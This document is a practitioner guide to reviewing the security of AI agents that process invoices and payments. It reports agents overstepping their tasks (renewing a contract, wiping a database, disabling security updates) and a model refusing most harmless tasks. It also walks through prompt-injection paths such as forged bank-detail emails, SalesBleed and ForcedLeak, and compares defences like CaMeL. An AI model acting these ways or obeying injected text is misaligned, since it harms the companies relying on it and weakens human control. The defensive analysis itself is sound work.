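# Security review and fallback procedures for AI agents that run business workflows

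## What the agent is, what it connects to, and how it can fail

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Besides producing text for a person to use, as a chatbot does, an agent can change a customer record, close a support ticket or start a payment. Companies now connect agents to their payment, customer, ticketing and HR systems.

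The agent works in a loop. At each turn, it collects an observation, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal and executes it, and the result feeds the next turn (Xu, 2026, *AI Agent Systems*). Unlike earlier language-model systems, agents work towards objectives that nobody has fully specified and run without continuous human intervention, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

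### An invented invoice agent

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an agent that reads 400 emailed invoices a day and matches each one to a purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy. The agent also edits supplier records when an address or bank account changes, posts invoices to the ledger and starts a payment workflow. Editing, posting and paying are consequential actions, meaning actions that move money, change important records, disclose data or commit the organisation.

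Some real products of this kind have much less authority than the invented agent. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the details, matches the supplier and prepares a draft, for up to 100 emails a day. A person must approve any new supplier record and any conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice, and the agent never posts an invoice by itself. The invented agent posts invoices and also starts payments. It also goes beyond the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

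### From a tool call to a changed record

Suppose a packaging supplier emails the invented company an invoice for $4,180. The email's arrival is a trigger, an event that starts an automated process, which here is the agent.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, defines a harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. For this invoice, the harness starts by sending the model the company's instructions, the text of the email and a description of each available tool. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as "look up purchase order" or "start payment". Its description includes a schema, which specifies the inputs the operation takes.

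After a few turns matching the invoice to its order, the model produces a tool call containing the name "start payment", a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Nothing has yet happened in any business system. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models emit a structured request and never run anything themselves. Other code performs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. A company can therefore put a check that does not depend on the model's judgement between the request and its execution.

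Many harnesses pass the request on through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call external tools. Anthropic introduced it to replace the custom integration that each new data source had needed (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The program that contains the agent, called the host, creates clients, controls which connections they may make, and enforces security policy, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Each client sends requests to a server that offers tools. Since the July 2026 version, every request is self-contained and includes the client's identity, with the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the client and server can authorise the call without opening its contents. Developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model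 Context Protocol, 2026).

In the invented company, the MCP server passes the request to a workflow platform, a product that runs predefined chains of steps across business systems when a trigger fires, in this case the agent's call. Microsoft's *Create agent flows* gives a close parallel from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. With one call, an agent can start a workflow that extracts the details of an invoice, creates a record in the finance system, asks a manager for approval, marks the invoice for payment and emails the supplier.

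Each step reaches its business system through a connector, which lets an agent or workflow read from or write to that system. Microsoft describes most of the connectors it hosts as a proxy or wrapper around an API, the interface other programs use to operate the system. The connector turns "mark for payment" into the specific request that the finance system accepts. A short reply, such as "payment workflow started", returns through the connector, and the harness adds it to the model's context. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools.

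### Effects that never reach the model

That reply usually covers little beyond the call itself, partly because the workflow can keep running after it replies. According to Microsoft's *Create an agent flow as a tool*, a workflow must answer the agent within 100 seconds, but its designer can place slower steps after the answer, and those can run for up to 30 days. The invented agent could receive its confirmation on Monday and move on to the next invoice, while the workflow waits until Thursday for a manager's approval and then pays the first one.

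Business systems also react to changes in their own records. On Salesforce, a widely used platform for customer records, saving one record sets off the 20 steps listed in Salesforce's *Triggers and Order of Execution*. The platform runs the business's own code before and after the save, applies assignment and escalation rules, starts automated flows, and recalculates totals in the parent record and then in the parent's parent. After the database commits the changes, the platform sends emails and starts queued background jobs. If a flow changes another record, that record goes through the save procedure too.

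A routine correction can therefore have several further effects. Suppose the invented agent changes a supplier's payment terms from 60 days to 30. The finance system recalculates the due dates of nine open invoices, adds them to that night's payment run, sends approval requests to three budget holders and emails the supplier a notice. The tool returns only "supplier updated", so its response tells the model nothing about these effects.

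*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with this in a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for running IT departments, with 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. In one logged example, a single update request produced 88 recorded changes across four tables. In another, two workflows interact. One lowers a user's security clearance when that user holds more than three assets, such as laptops. The other takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user has. An agent assigns two more assets to a user and receives a success message each time, unaware that the first assignment has lowered the user's clearance below the level that existing assets require.

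Gupta and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 50 tasks, averaging 13 actions each, with rules to follow. When the models saw only tool replies, they reached the goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but did so without breaking a rule in only 2% to 8%. When they also saw a log of every relevant database change, the share completed without breaking a rule rose to between 14% and 30%. These figures overstate the danger in routine work, because the tasks were designed as traps, and newer models would probably score higher. But even a more capable model cannot get information from a tool's reply that the platform leaves out. The models still failed most tasks with full logs, so a company cannot rely on the agent to notice side effects even where it can supply the data. Someone has to trace what each tool call triggers before the agent gets permission to make it.

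### An unexpected subscription renewal

Hidden effects are a problem for any software that calls a workflow. Agents have the additional problem that they can take actions outside their assigned task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the subscription, so the agent tries to renew it. The company may already permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

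| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice | Reviews it and submits it | Matches it to fixed rules and processes it | Interprets it and processes it with approved tools |
| The lapsing subscription | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | Stops, because no rule covers the action | May infer that renewal helps the task, and try to pay |
| What sets the limit | An approval policy tied to the person's role | The validation rules themselves | Authority for the given task only, with separate approval beyond it |

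The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of employees and conventional software. Busy clerks do pay renewals that they should have queried. A rule-based system would also pay a renewal that arrived as an ordinary invoice from a known vendor, below the spending limit, if its rules had no field for "new contract". But conventional software would not go looking for the renewal, and it halts or raises an exception when an input fits no rule. An employee faced with a case outside their instructions can ask someone.

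An agent has no such built-in limit. It is useful because it can continue when the input is incomplete. For example, it can find the right purchase order when the supplier has mistyped the number, or read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout. Microsoft recommends combining agents with workflows because agents can handle ambiguity that breaks a fixed workflow, while workflows maintain a structure that agents might drift from. The flexibility that lets an agent find the mistyped order can also lead to the renewal. The agent may also behave inconsistently, since identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note. A test in which the agent left the renewal alone is therefore weak evidence that it will do so next time.

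Spending limits and lists of approved vendors would not block the renewal either, because it complies with both. The problem is that the renewal falls outside the agent's task, so the company has to define what the task includes and enforce that boundary outside the model.

### Four kinds of failure

OpenAI lists eight classes of attack and failure for companies to test, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups. For people who run a workflow, it helps to sort failures by cause, because the cause determines who can fix them. The cause may be an outsider who manipulates the agent, a mistake by the agent itself, a failure in a connected service, or an intruder who has gained access to the platform or its credentials.

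Outsiders manipulate an agent mainly through the material it reads. Prompt injection is text in this material which the model follows as if it were an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of phishing emails containing malicious prompts that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the invented company, the small print of an invoice contains an instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number, and the agent edits the record.

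An agent can make a wrong payment without any attacker involved. It can misread a document or take an instruction further than anyone intended, as in the agencies' example of an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to maximise uptime. The invented agent mistakes a credit note, which records money that the supplier owes, for an invoice and pays it. At 400 invoices a day, a 1% error rate means four wrong entries daily. Microsoft warns that its invoice agent can match the wrong vendor or choose the wrong account, and tells users to review every draft.

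Connected services can also fail, sometimes while the agent is working correctly. The simplest failures are visible. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is down, so the harness returns the message to the model marked as an error, and the model tells the user. A lost reply is harder to handle because the action may have gone through. For example, the bank accepts a payment from the invented company, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent pays again. A job with several steps can also stop halfway. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe partial failures after which one agent produces made-up output and other agents treat it as true.

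An intruder who controls the platform or holds its credentials can bypass the model. In a scenario from the same agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's identity. At the invented company, a thief could steal the payment connector's access token and start payments directly while the agent goes on processing invoices as usual.

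These causes can combine. For example, a compromised tool can feed injected instructions back to the model. Different causes can also leave identical traces. A wrong bank account number in the invented company's supplier file might come from a doctored invoice, an invoice the agent misread, a synchronisation fault that restored old data, or a stolen token. Switching off the agent would stop further edits in the first two cases, but the faulty synchronisation would keep running and the thief would still have the token.

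## Listing what the agent can do and setting the depth of review

A review begins with an inventory of every agent the company runs, including pilots, because these often hold working credentials. OpenAI recommends that each entry record an accountable owner, the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

The entry should also record the workflows that each action triggers and the identity under which the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to use only components whose owner fully understands them, including any processes they may trigger. They also recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. The company should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is missing from it.

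The entry for the invented invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders, post them and start payment. Signing or renewing contracts is outside the task |
| Systems | Accounts mailbox, purchase-order system, supplier file, ledger, workflow platform |
| Data | Invoices, orders, and contact and bank details for 1,200 suppliers, some of them sole traders |
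| Actions | Read email; match invoice; edit supplier address, payment terms or bank account; post invoice; start payment workflow |
| Downstream workflows | New payment terms: due dates move, the payment run changes, budget holders get approval requests, the supplier gets a notice. Payment: the bank transfers money, the supplier gets an email |
| Identity used | The agent's own service account, shared with no employee and no other agent |

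The owner is the head of accounts payable, because the engineer who built the agent cannot judge whether a payment was right. The exclusion under "purpose" covers cases like the subscription renewal. Sole traders appear under "data" because their details are personal data, and a leak could trigger legal reporting duties. If the agent used a clerk's login, nobody could later tell its edits from the clerk's.

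The downstream field takes the longest to fill in because someone has to trace each action through the business systems' settings or try it on a test copy.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI uses three terms to turn such an entry into a risk estimate. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it can still cause with all enforced limits in place. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can bring about before an independent decision is required.

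In the invented company, the reachable surface is everything in the systems, data, actions and downstream rows. The other two measures depend on the controls. Suppose the company lets the workflow make payments of up to $5,000 without a manager's approval, to keep up with 400 invoices a day, and has it refuse anything larger. The maximum completed effect is then a series of $5,000 payments, because nobody has to make a decision between one payment and the next. If a manager had to approve each payment, the agent could only fill the manager's queue.

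Neither arrangement limits the agent's changes to the supplier file. The agent can replace a supplier's bank account number without a second approval, and the next payment to that supplier goes to the new account. A clerk who sees a familiar name and the right amount might send $60,000 there. Although the edit moves no money, it can cost more than any payment the agent is allowed to start.

Read access can also cause harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

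### Rating each action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They provide no scale, so a company has to choose its own. The invented company uses plain words:

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and match an invoice | Low | High, because layouts vary | Full, unless data leaves the company |
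| Change a supplier's address | Low | Medium | Good |
| Post an invoice to the ledger | Medium | Medium | Good, by a reversing entry |
| Start a payment of up to $5,000 | Medium once, high in a series | Medium | Poor after the bank has paid |
| Change a supplier's bank account | High | Medium, because anyone can email a request | Good for the record, poor for money already sent |

It is safer to look first for actions that have a high impact and are hard to reverse, and to let likelihood justify more care but never less. Multiplying the three ratings into one score would be a mistake because a frequent, harmless mismatch could score the same as a rare diversion of funds.

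Whether an action can be undone depends on how the agent carries it out as well as on what the action is. ITPro reports that an AI agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent used the API of Railway, the startup's cloud provider, which carried out deletions immediately, without confirmation or undo. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard could have changed their mind. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Railway later recovered the data and added safeguards for agents.

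A reviewer should therefore rate how reversible an action is by the route the agent uses. In the invented company, clerks can cancel a bank transfer until four in the afternoon, so they would probably call payments reversible. But if the agent's connector sends instant transfers, the agent's payments can't be reversed.

### Why public incidents cannot supply the likelihood

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to rate, and published incident counts offer little help. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security software company Cyera, is the largest recent collection of cases without an attacker. The researchers started with 7,246 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and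 group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system had directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

The researchers class 137 cases in the collection as real-world damage. Of these, 65 involve deleted data or code, mostly by coding agents that could run destructive commands without confirmation. The invoice agent cannot run such commands, so this largest group has little bearing on it. The 23 cases in which the damage was hard to see, such as made-up records that passed as real data, are more relevant. Runaway costs also matter. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate $47,000 bills from agents stuck in loops.

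The counts need careful reading. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, but the text gives 65 and 19. Some examples rest on a single user's complaint in a public issue tracker. Others have little to do with office work, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers. The Sears case, in which 3.7 million customer records were exposed, seems more likely to have been caused by a badly configured database than by an agent's action.

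Even a complete list of incidents could not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running over those 32 months or how many actions they took. Dividing 188 by 344 gives 55%, but that is only a share of the incidents Cyera selected. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour public and dramatic cases, so quiet errors are missing, as are the actions that went well. Reported cases jumped starting in December 2025, which the researchers put down to companies letting agents act unattended, but wider use and closer press attention would produce the same jump. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells protection against this kind of damage.

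Surveys have a similar limit. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a figure from the research firm EMA that is based on the number of companies affected, so a company with one out-of-scope action in a million counts the same as a company with one every hour.

A company can get a usable error rate only from its own work. The invented company could have the agent draft 2,000 invoices, about a week's volume, while clerks check every one. If 20 drafts were wrong, the error rate would be 1%. The company would learn little about attacks from this trial, however, because attackers choose when to act and adapt their methods.

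### Working out the exposure

A company can estimate how much money is at risk without knowing the likelihood. It multiplies the payment cap by the number of payments allowed per hour and by the hours until someone detects the problem and stops the agent:

**exposure = payment cap × payments per hour × hours to detection**

With a $5,000 cap per payment and 20 payments an hour, the invented company could lose up to $300,000 if it takes three hours to detect a problem. Halving the payment rate and detecting the problem within one hour would reduce this to $50,000.

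| Payment cap | Payments an hour | Hours to detection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 | 3 | $300,000 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 1 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 15 | $1,500,000 |

Faster detection helps more here than the lower rate, and does not slow the work. At 20 payments an hour, the agent needs 20 hours to pay 400 invoices one by one. At 10 an hour, it can make only 240 payments a day, so the company would have to combine invoices from the same supplier or hand some to clerks.

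The last row shows what happens if detection times are optimistic. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. An average across many companies and kinds of incident does not predict how fast one accounts department would notice bad payments, but a company that assumes one hour should have timed itself in a drill. The estimate also has to include the time it takes to stop payments. At 20 payments an hour, half an hour spent looking for the person who can switch off the agent adds $50,000.

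The result is a ceiling for one action, and it holds only if the payment system itself enforces the cap and the rate. Instructing the model to stay under $5,000 is not enough. The ceiling also does not cover leaked data or payments diverted after a bank account change.

It also underrates slow errors. If four wrong invoices a day each lead to a $5,000 payment, the company loses up to $20,000 a day. No alarm goes off, because four odd payments look like normal business. If the accounts team doesn't notice until it reconciles the books after 20 working days, the exposure is $400,000, more than in the three-hour burst.

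### What to let the agent do

Having rated the actions, the company has to decide which ones to permit, and the published advice conflicts. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance of six national agencies on May 1. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners base their advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks on five kinds of risk:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job needs, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings.
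- **Design and configuration:** a support system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on uses the outdated approval to reach billing and refunds.
- **Behaviour:** an agent does something that its owner never wanted. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them.
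- **Structure:** faults spread through connected agents and tools. A small flaw in handing over tasks can make agents replan again and again until the system runs out of resources.
- **Accountability:** several agents share a job such as approving payments, and nobody can work out which one caused an error.

The agencies argue that these risks interact in ways that are hard to predict and that current tests only partly capture real conditions. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may carry less risk.

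Security standards for AI agents are immature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing control overlays for AI systems, a project known until recently as COSAiS. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology, and its use is voluntary. Two of the five planned use cases cover agents, one for single agents and one for groups. In a January outline, NIST (2026) placed the agent volume last in the series. It planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

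The project is behind that schedule. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, which covers predictive AI. NIST last updated the page on October 20, 2026, when it renamed the project COSIS. An executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A company reviewing an agent now has no NIST overlay for agents, even in draft, and has to work from the general catalogue.

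OpenAI supports wider use, but recommends starting with a clear purpose and narrow access, then expanding what the agent may do as evidence builds that the limits work. It mainly argues that controls that obstruct legitimate work discourage people from using the approved agent or push them to unsupervised tools. OpenAI sells agents and profits from this advice. The agencies have the opposite bias because they are held responsible for security failures but not for the time clerks spend on invoices.

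For the invoice agent, the two positions differ mainly over whether an enforced rule can sometimes take the clerk's place. Under the agencies' rule, the agent could read invoices, match them and prepare drafts, though even this stretches "non-sensitive", because invoices contain bank details. Clerks would post and pay. At one minute per draft, checking 400 drafts takes nearly seven hours, or about one full-time job. OpenAI would let the agent post and pay within limits, but it also wants an independent check before an agent sends funds or changes records.

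OpenAI's argument is stronger for small payments. The invented company can test the cap and the hourly limit by trying to exceed them, without having to predict what the model will do. If the limits hold and the company can bear a $50,000 loss, the agent can pay matched invoices to established suppliers. The agencies' caution is justified for changes to bank accounts, because a payment cap on the agent does not limit the losses that a bad change can cause. The company should assign those changes to a clerk who phones the supplier on a known number.

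### How deep the review should go

The agent's most dangerous action determines the depth of review for the whole agent. Averaging the risk across actions would be misleading because the same model reads the emails and starts the payments, so a bad instruction in an email can trigger any action the agent can take. OpenAI also advises testing capabilities in combination. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each look acceptable, but together they make it possible for data to leak.

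Reviewing an agent that only reads and drafts might take its owner and a security colleague half a day. They confirm the inventory entry and check that the agent cannot write to any system. If the agent can post to the ledger, the reviewers should also make a wrong entry on purpose and reverse it. An agent with payment authority needs a full review, which covers the outside text that reaches the agent, its connectors and credentials, and the enforcement of every limit, and includes a timed drill in stopping the agent.

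A company can spend less on review by dividing the work between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. In the example company, one agent could read the mail and draft entries, and a second could start payments from approved entries without ever seeing an email. The first agent would then need only the lighter review, provided that it passes on only fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, and no free text.

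The depth of review also has to change as the agent changes. OpenAI recommends a new assessment whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different execution environment. In the invented company, raising the payment cap from $5,000 to $20,000 takes a one-line settings change but increases the exposure from $50,000 to $200,000.

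## Tracing how outside content can cause an unwanted action

The full review of an agent with payment authority starts with the text that reaches it from outside the company. OpenAI advises reviewers to trace the path from untrusted content to a consequential effect, then identify the independent boundary that limits the effect. In practice, a reviewer lists every place where an outsider can write something the model will read, follows that text to the tools the model can call, and notes what each call would change. For each change, the reviewer names the limit that would still hold if the model did what an attacker wanted.

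A line in the agent's instructions such as "ignore suspicious requests" works only if the model obeys it, so it is not an independent limit. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may comply and waste time, but the repository's rules block the package and the agent is not authorized to merge its own changes, so the attack does not reach the product.

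### Where outsiders can write

In the invented company, the invoice email is the obvious source, but the model also reads text from less obvious places:

| What the model reads (invented) | Who can write it | Why a reviewer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Email text, subject line and sender name | Anyone | The sender name looks like proof of identity but is free text |
| PDF attachments | Anyone | A PDF can contain text too small or pale for a clerk to notice |
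| Order lines copied from a supplier's quote | Suppliers | The purchase-order system is internal |
| Notes in the supplier file | Anyone who fills in the "become a supplier" web form | The record looks like the company's own data |
| Replies from an outside tax-number lookup | The service, or an intruder in it | The reply looks purely technical |
| The agent's notes on earlier invoices | Anyone whose text the agent has summarised | The agent wrote them itself |

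Any of the six sources can lead to any action, but the reviewer does not have to examine every combination. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment cap inside the payment system applies wherever the bad text came from. The reviewer can therefore complete most of the review by listing the sources once and setting one limit for each action.

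### An email asking for new bank details

Suppose an email arrives in the packaging supplier's name. It states that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The trace runs as follows:

1. **Source:** the email lands in the accounts mailbox, where anyone can write.
2. **Model:** the harness adds the text to the model's context, next to the company's instructions.
3. **Tool:** the model calls "edit supplier" with the supplier's number and the new account number.
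4. **Effect:** every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account, including payments that clerks make.
5. **Independent limit:** none. The $5,000 cap applies to the agent's payments and has no effect on its edits.

The email contains no hidden instruction, and its wording can be identical to a genuine request. Fraudsters sent letters like this to human clerks long before companies had agents. Another attacker might hide a command in the small print of an invoice. A filter that looks for commands has some chance of catching the hidden command but almost none of catching the email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, uses the term "parameter injection" for attacks that make an agent call a legitimate tool with values the attacker chose.

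Assigning bank changes to a clerk who phones the supplier blocks this path only if the agent's credentials can no longer edit the account field. If they still can, the agent can bypass the clerk. The phone number must also come from a record the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, an earlier email could have caused the agent to change the number. With both restrictions, the email alone can only add a request to the clerk's queue.

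Different limits apply to other requests in the same mailbox. A fake invoice needs a matching purchase order before it can be paid, and the cap and the hourly limit apply to any payment. No limit applies to a request to shorten payment terms from 60 days to 30. The reviewer might accept that path because the company would owe the same amount, only a month earlier, and could change the terms back.

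### Why the model cannot be the limit

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. The harness marks which parts come from the company and which come from an email, and developers train models to give the company's text priority. But the model computes its next output from the whole sequence, and nothing in that computation enforces the learned priority, so words in the email can still influence a tool call.

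Databases had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never executes the text. The same fix does not work in a language model, because the model has to interpret the email to get anything useful out of it.

Even with perfect separation, the sentence "please use our new account" would be legitimate if the supplier wrote it and fraudulent if a stranger did. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an attacker wrote it.

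### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outside parties. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one capability prevents this kind of theft.

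Meta published a related "Rule of Two" in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If the job needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval.

If the company stopped the invoice agent from sending messages, the agent would pass Willison's test but could still redirect payments. It would still fail Meta's Rule of Two, because the rule's third property includes changes to records. But Meta's rule would permit an agent that reads strangers' emails and starts payments if it had no access to sensitive systems or data, even though a stranger's email could still cause a payment. Both rules are quick ways to spot a dangerous combination before doing the full trace.

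The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. The invented agent has no "send email" tool, but when it edits a record, the finance system emails the supplier. If that email includes any text the model wrote, it is an outward channel.

### SalesBleed

Salesforce customers faced a real case of this combination in 2026. On September 24, Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, published a set of weaknesses in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, under the name SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the outside content came in through Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that turns a form on a public website into a customer record. When an employee later asked the agent to process the record, the agent followed instructions that a stranger had put in the form. The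 attacker needed no login, and the employee did not have to click anything.

The data leaked in the demonstration included company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The agent could have sent anything its query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the harmful record also stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instruction. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses.

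Several limits failed or were missing. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control should have blocked links and images from unapproved addresses, but it misread some addresses, so data could leave through content that loads automatically, such as images and the link previews in Slack, a workplace chat service. Antipov reports that the agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content after the data had already left. In Slack, the agent could also post messages without asking the user or showing who had initiated them, so an outsider could use it to send phishing messages to staff.

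Zenity reported the problems on June 1. Salesforce had fixed the address filter by August 18, according to Poireault, while 三村 dates confirmation of the fix to August 19. From August 20, Slack posts showed who had initiated them. By September 21, the agent also had to get the user's confirmation before posting, which completed the fixes.

Similar flaws keep appearing, which is more worrying than any single one. In September 2025, the security firm Noma reported ForcedLeak, a data leak that began with the same Web-to-Lead form. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called it a classic case of the lethal trifecta. Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak with the list of permitted addresses that SalesBleed later bypassed. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in a Microsoft product. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead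 to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found in April 2026 that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both companies issued patches.

The ForcedLeak and SalesBleed fixes mostly blocked ways for data to leave, while text from public forms continued to reach the model. A customer can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can read. An agent that summarises one new lead doesn't need to query every account. The invented invoice agent needs the record of the supplier on the invoice, but not the bank details of the other 1,199 suppliers.

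### Four defences and what they cost

Companies can choose a model trained to resist injection, filter what it reads, separate the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts, or track where each piece of data came from. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on 57 tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel. A second model rewrote each attack up to six times, with only the success or failure of earlier versions as feedback. The table shows four of the defences on an older and a newer small model from OpenAI. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and "attacks" is the share of rewritten attacks that succeeded.

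| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL (separation and tracking) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE (tracking) | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

#### Model training

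The first row gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps. With no added defence, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a similar difference in 949 attack cases per model, with success rates of 36.1% on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and 0% on GPT-5.5.

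A model can have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too. A cautious model can also refuse useful work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the well-known test environment with attacks. That association would matter less in an accounts department, but a company should still count refusals when it compares models.

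#### Input filters

A filter scans incoming text and removes or flags anything that resembles an injection. PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's original, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. Another filter, ProtectAI, cut the completion rate from 46.7% to 1.7% on a second set of more open-ended tasks.

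Filters work worst when the agent's task is vague. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, requests that name the action but leave the details to a document, and requests that leave the action to the document too. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of the time, respectively. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the order is plausible because an attack can look like ordinary content when the agent's job is to do whatever a document asks. An instruction to "match this invoice to its order" is therefore safer than "deal with this email". Paying an invoice is still in the middle group, because the amount has to come from the document.

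#### Separating the reader from the actor

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. For an invoice, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the company's request and the tool descriptions, but never the email. It writes a short program: extract the invoice fields, look up the order, compare them and pay if they match.
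2. A second model reads the email and extracts the fields. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The first two steps separate reading from acting. Text in the email cannot add a "change bank account" step because the planning model finishes the program without reading the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that outside text can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes. If the hypothetical program pays invoices under $5,000 and sends larger ones to a manager, an attacker can trigger the payment branch by asking for $4,990.

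Separation can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The coordinating agent copied text from a database, including an attacker's sentence, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

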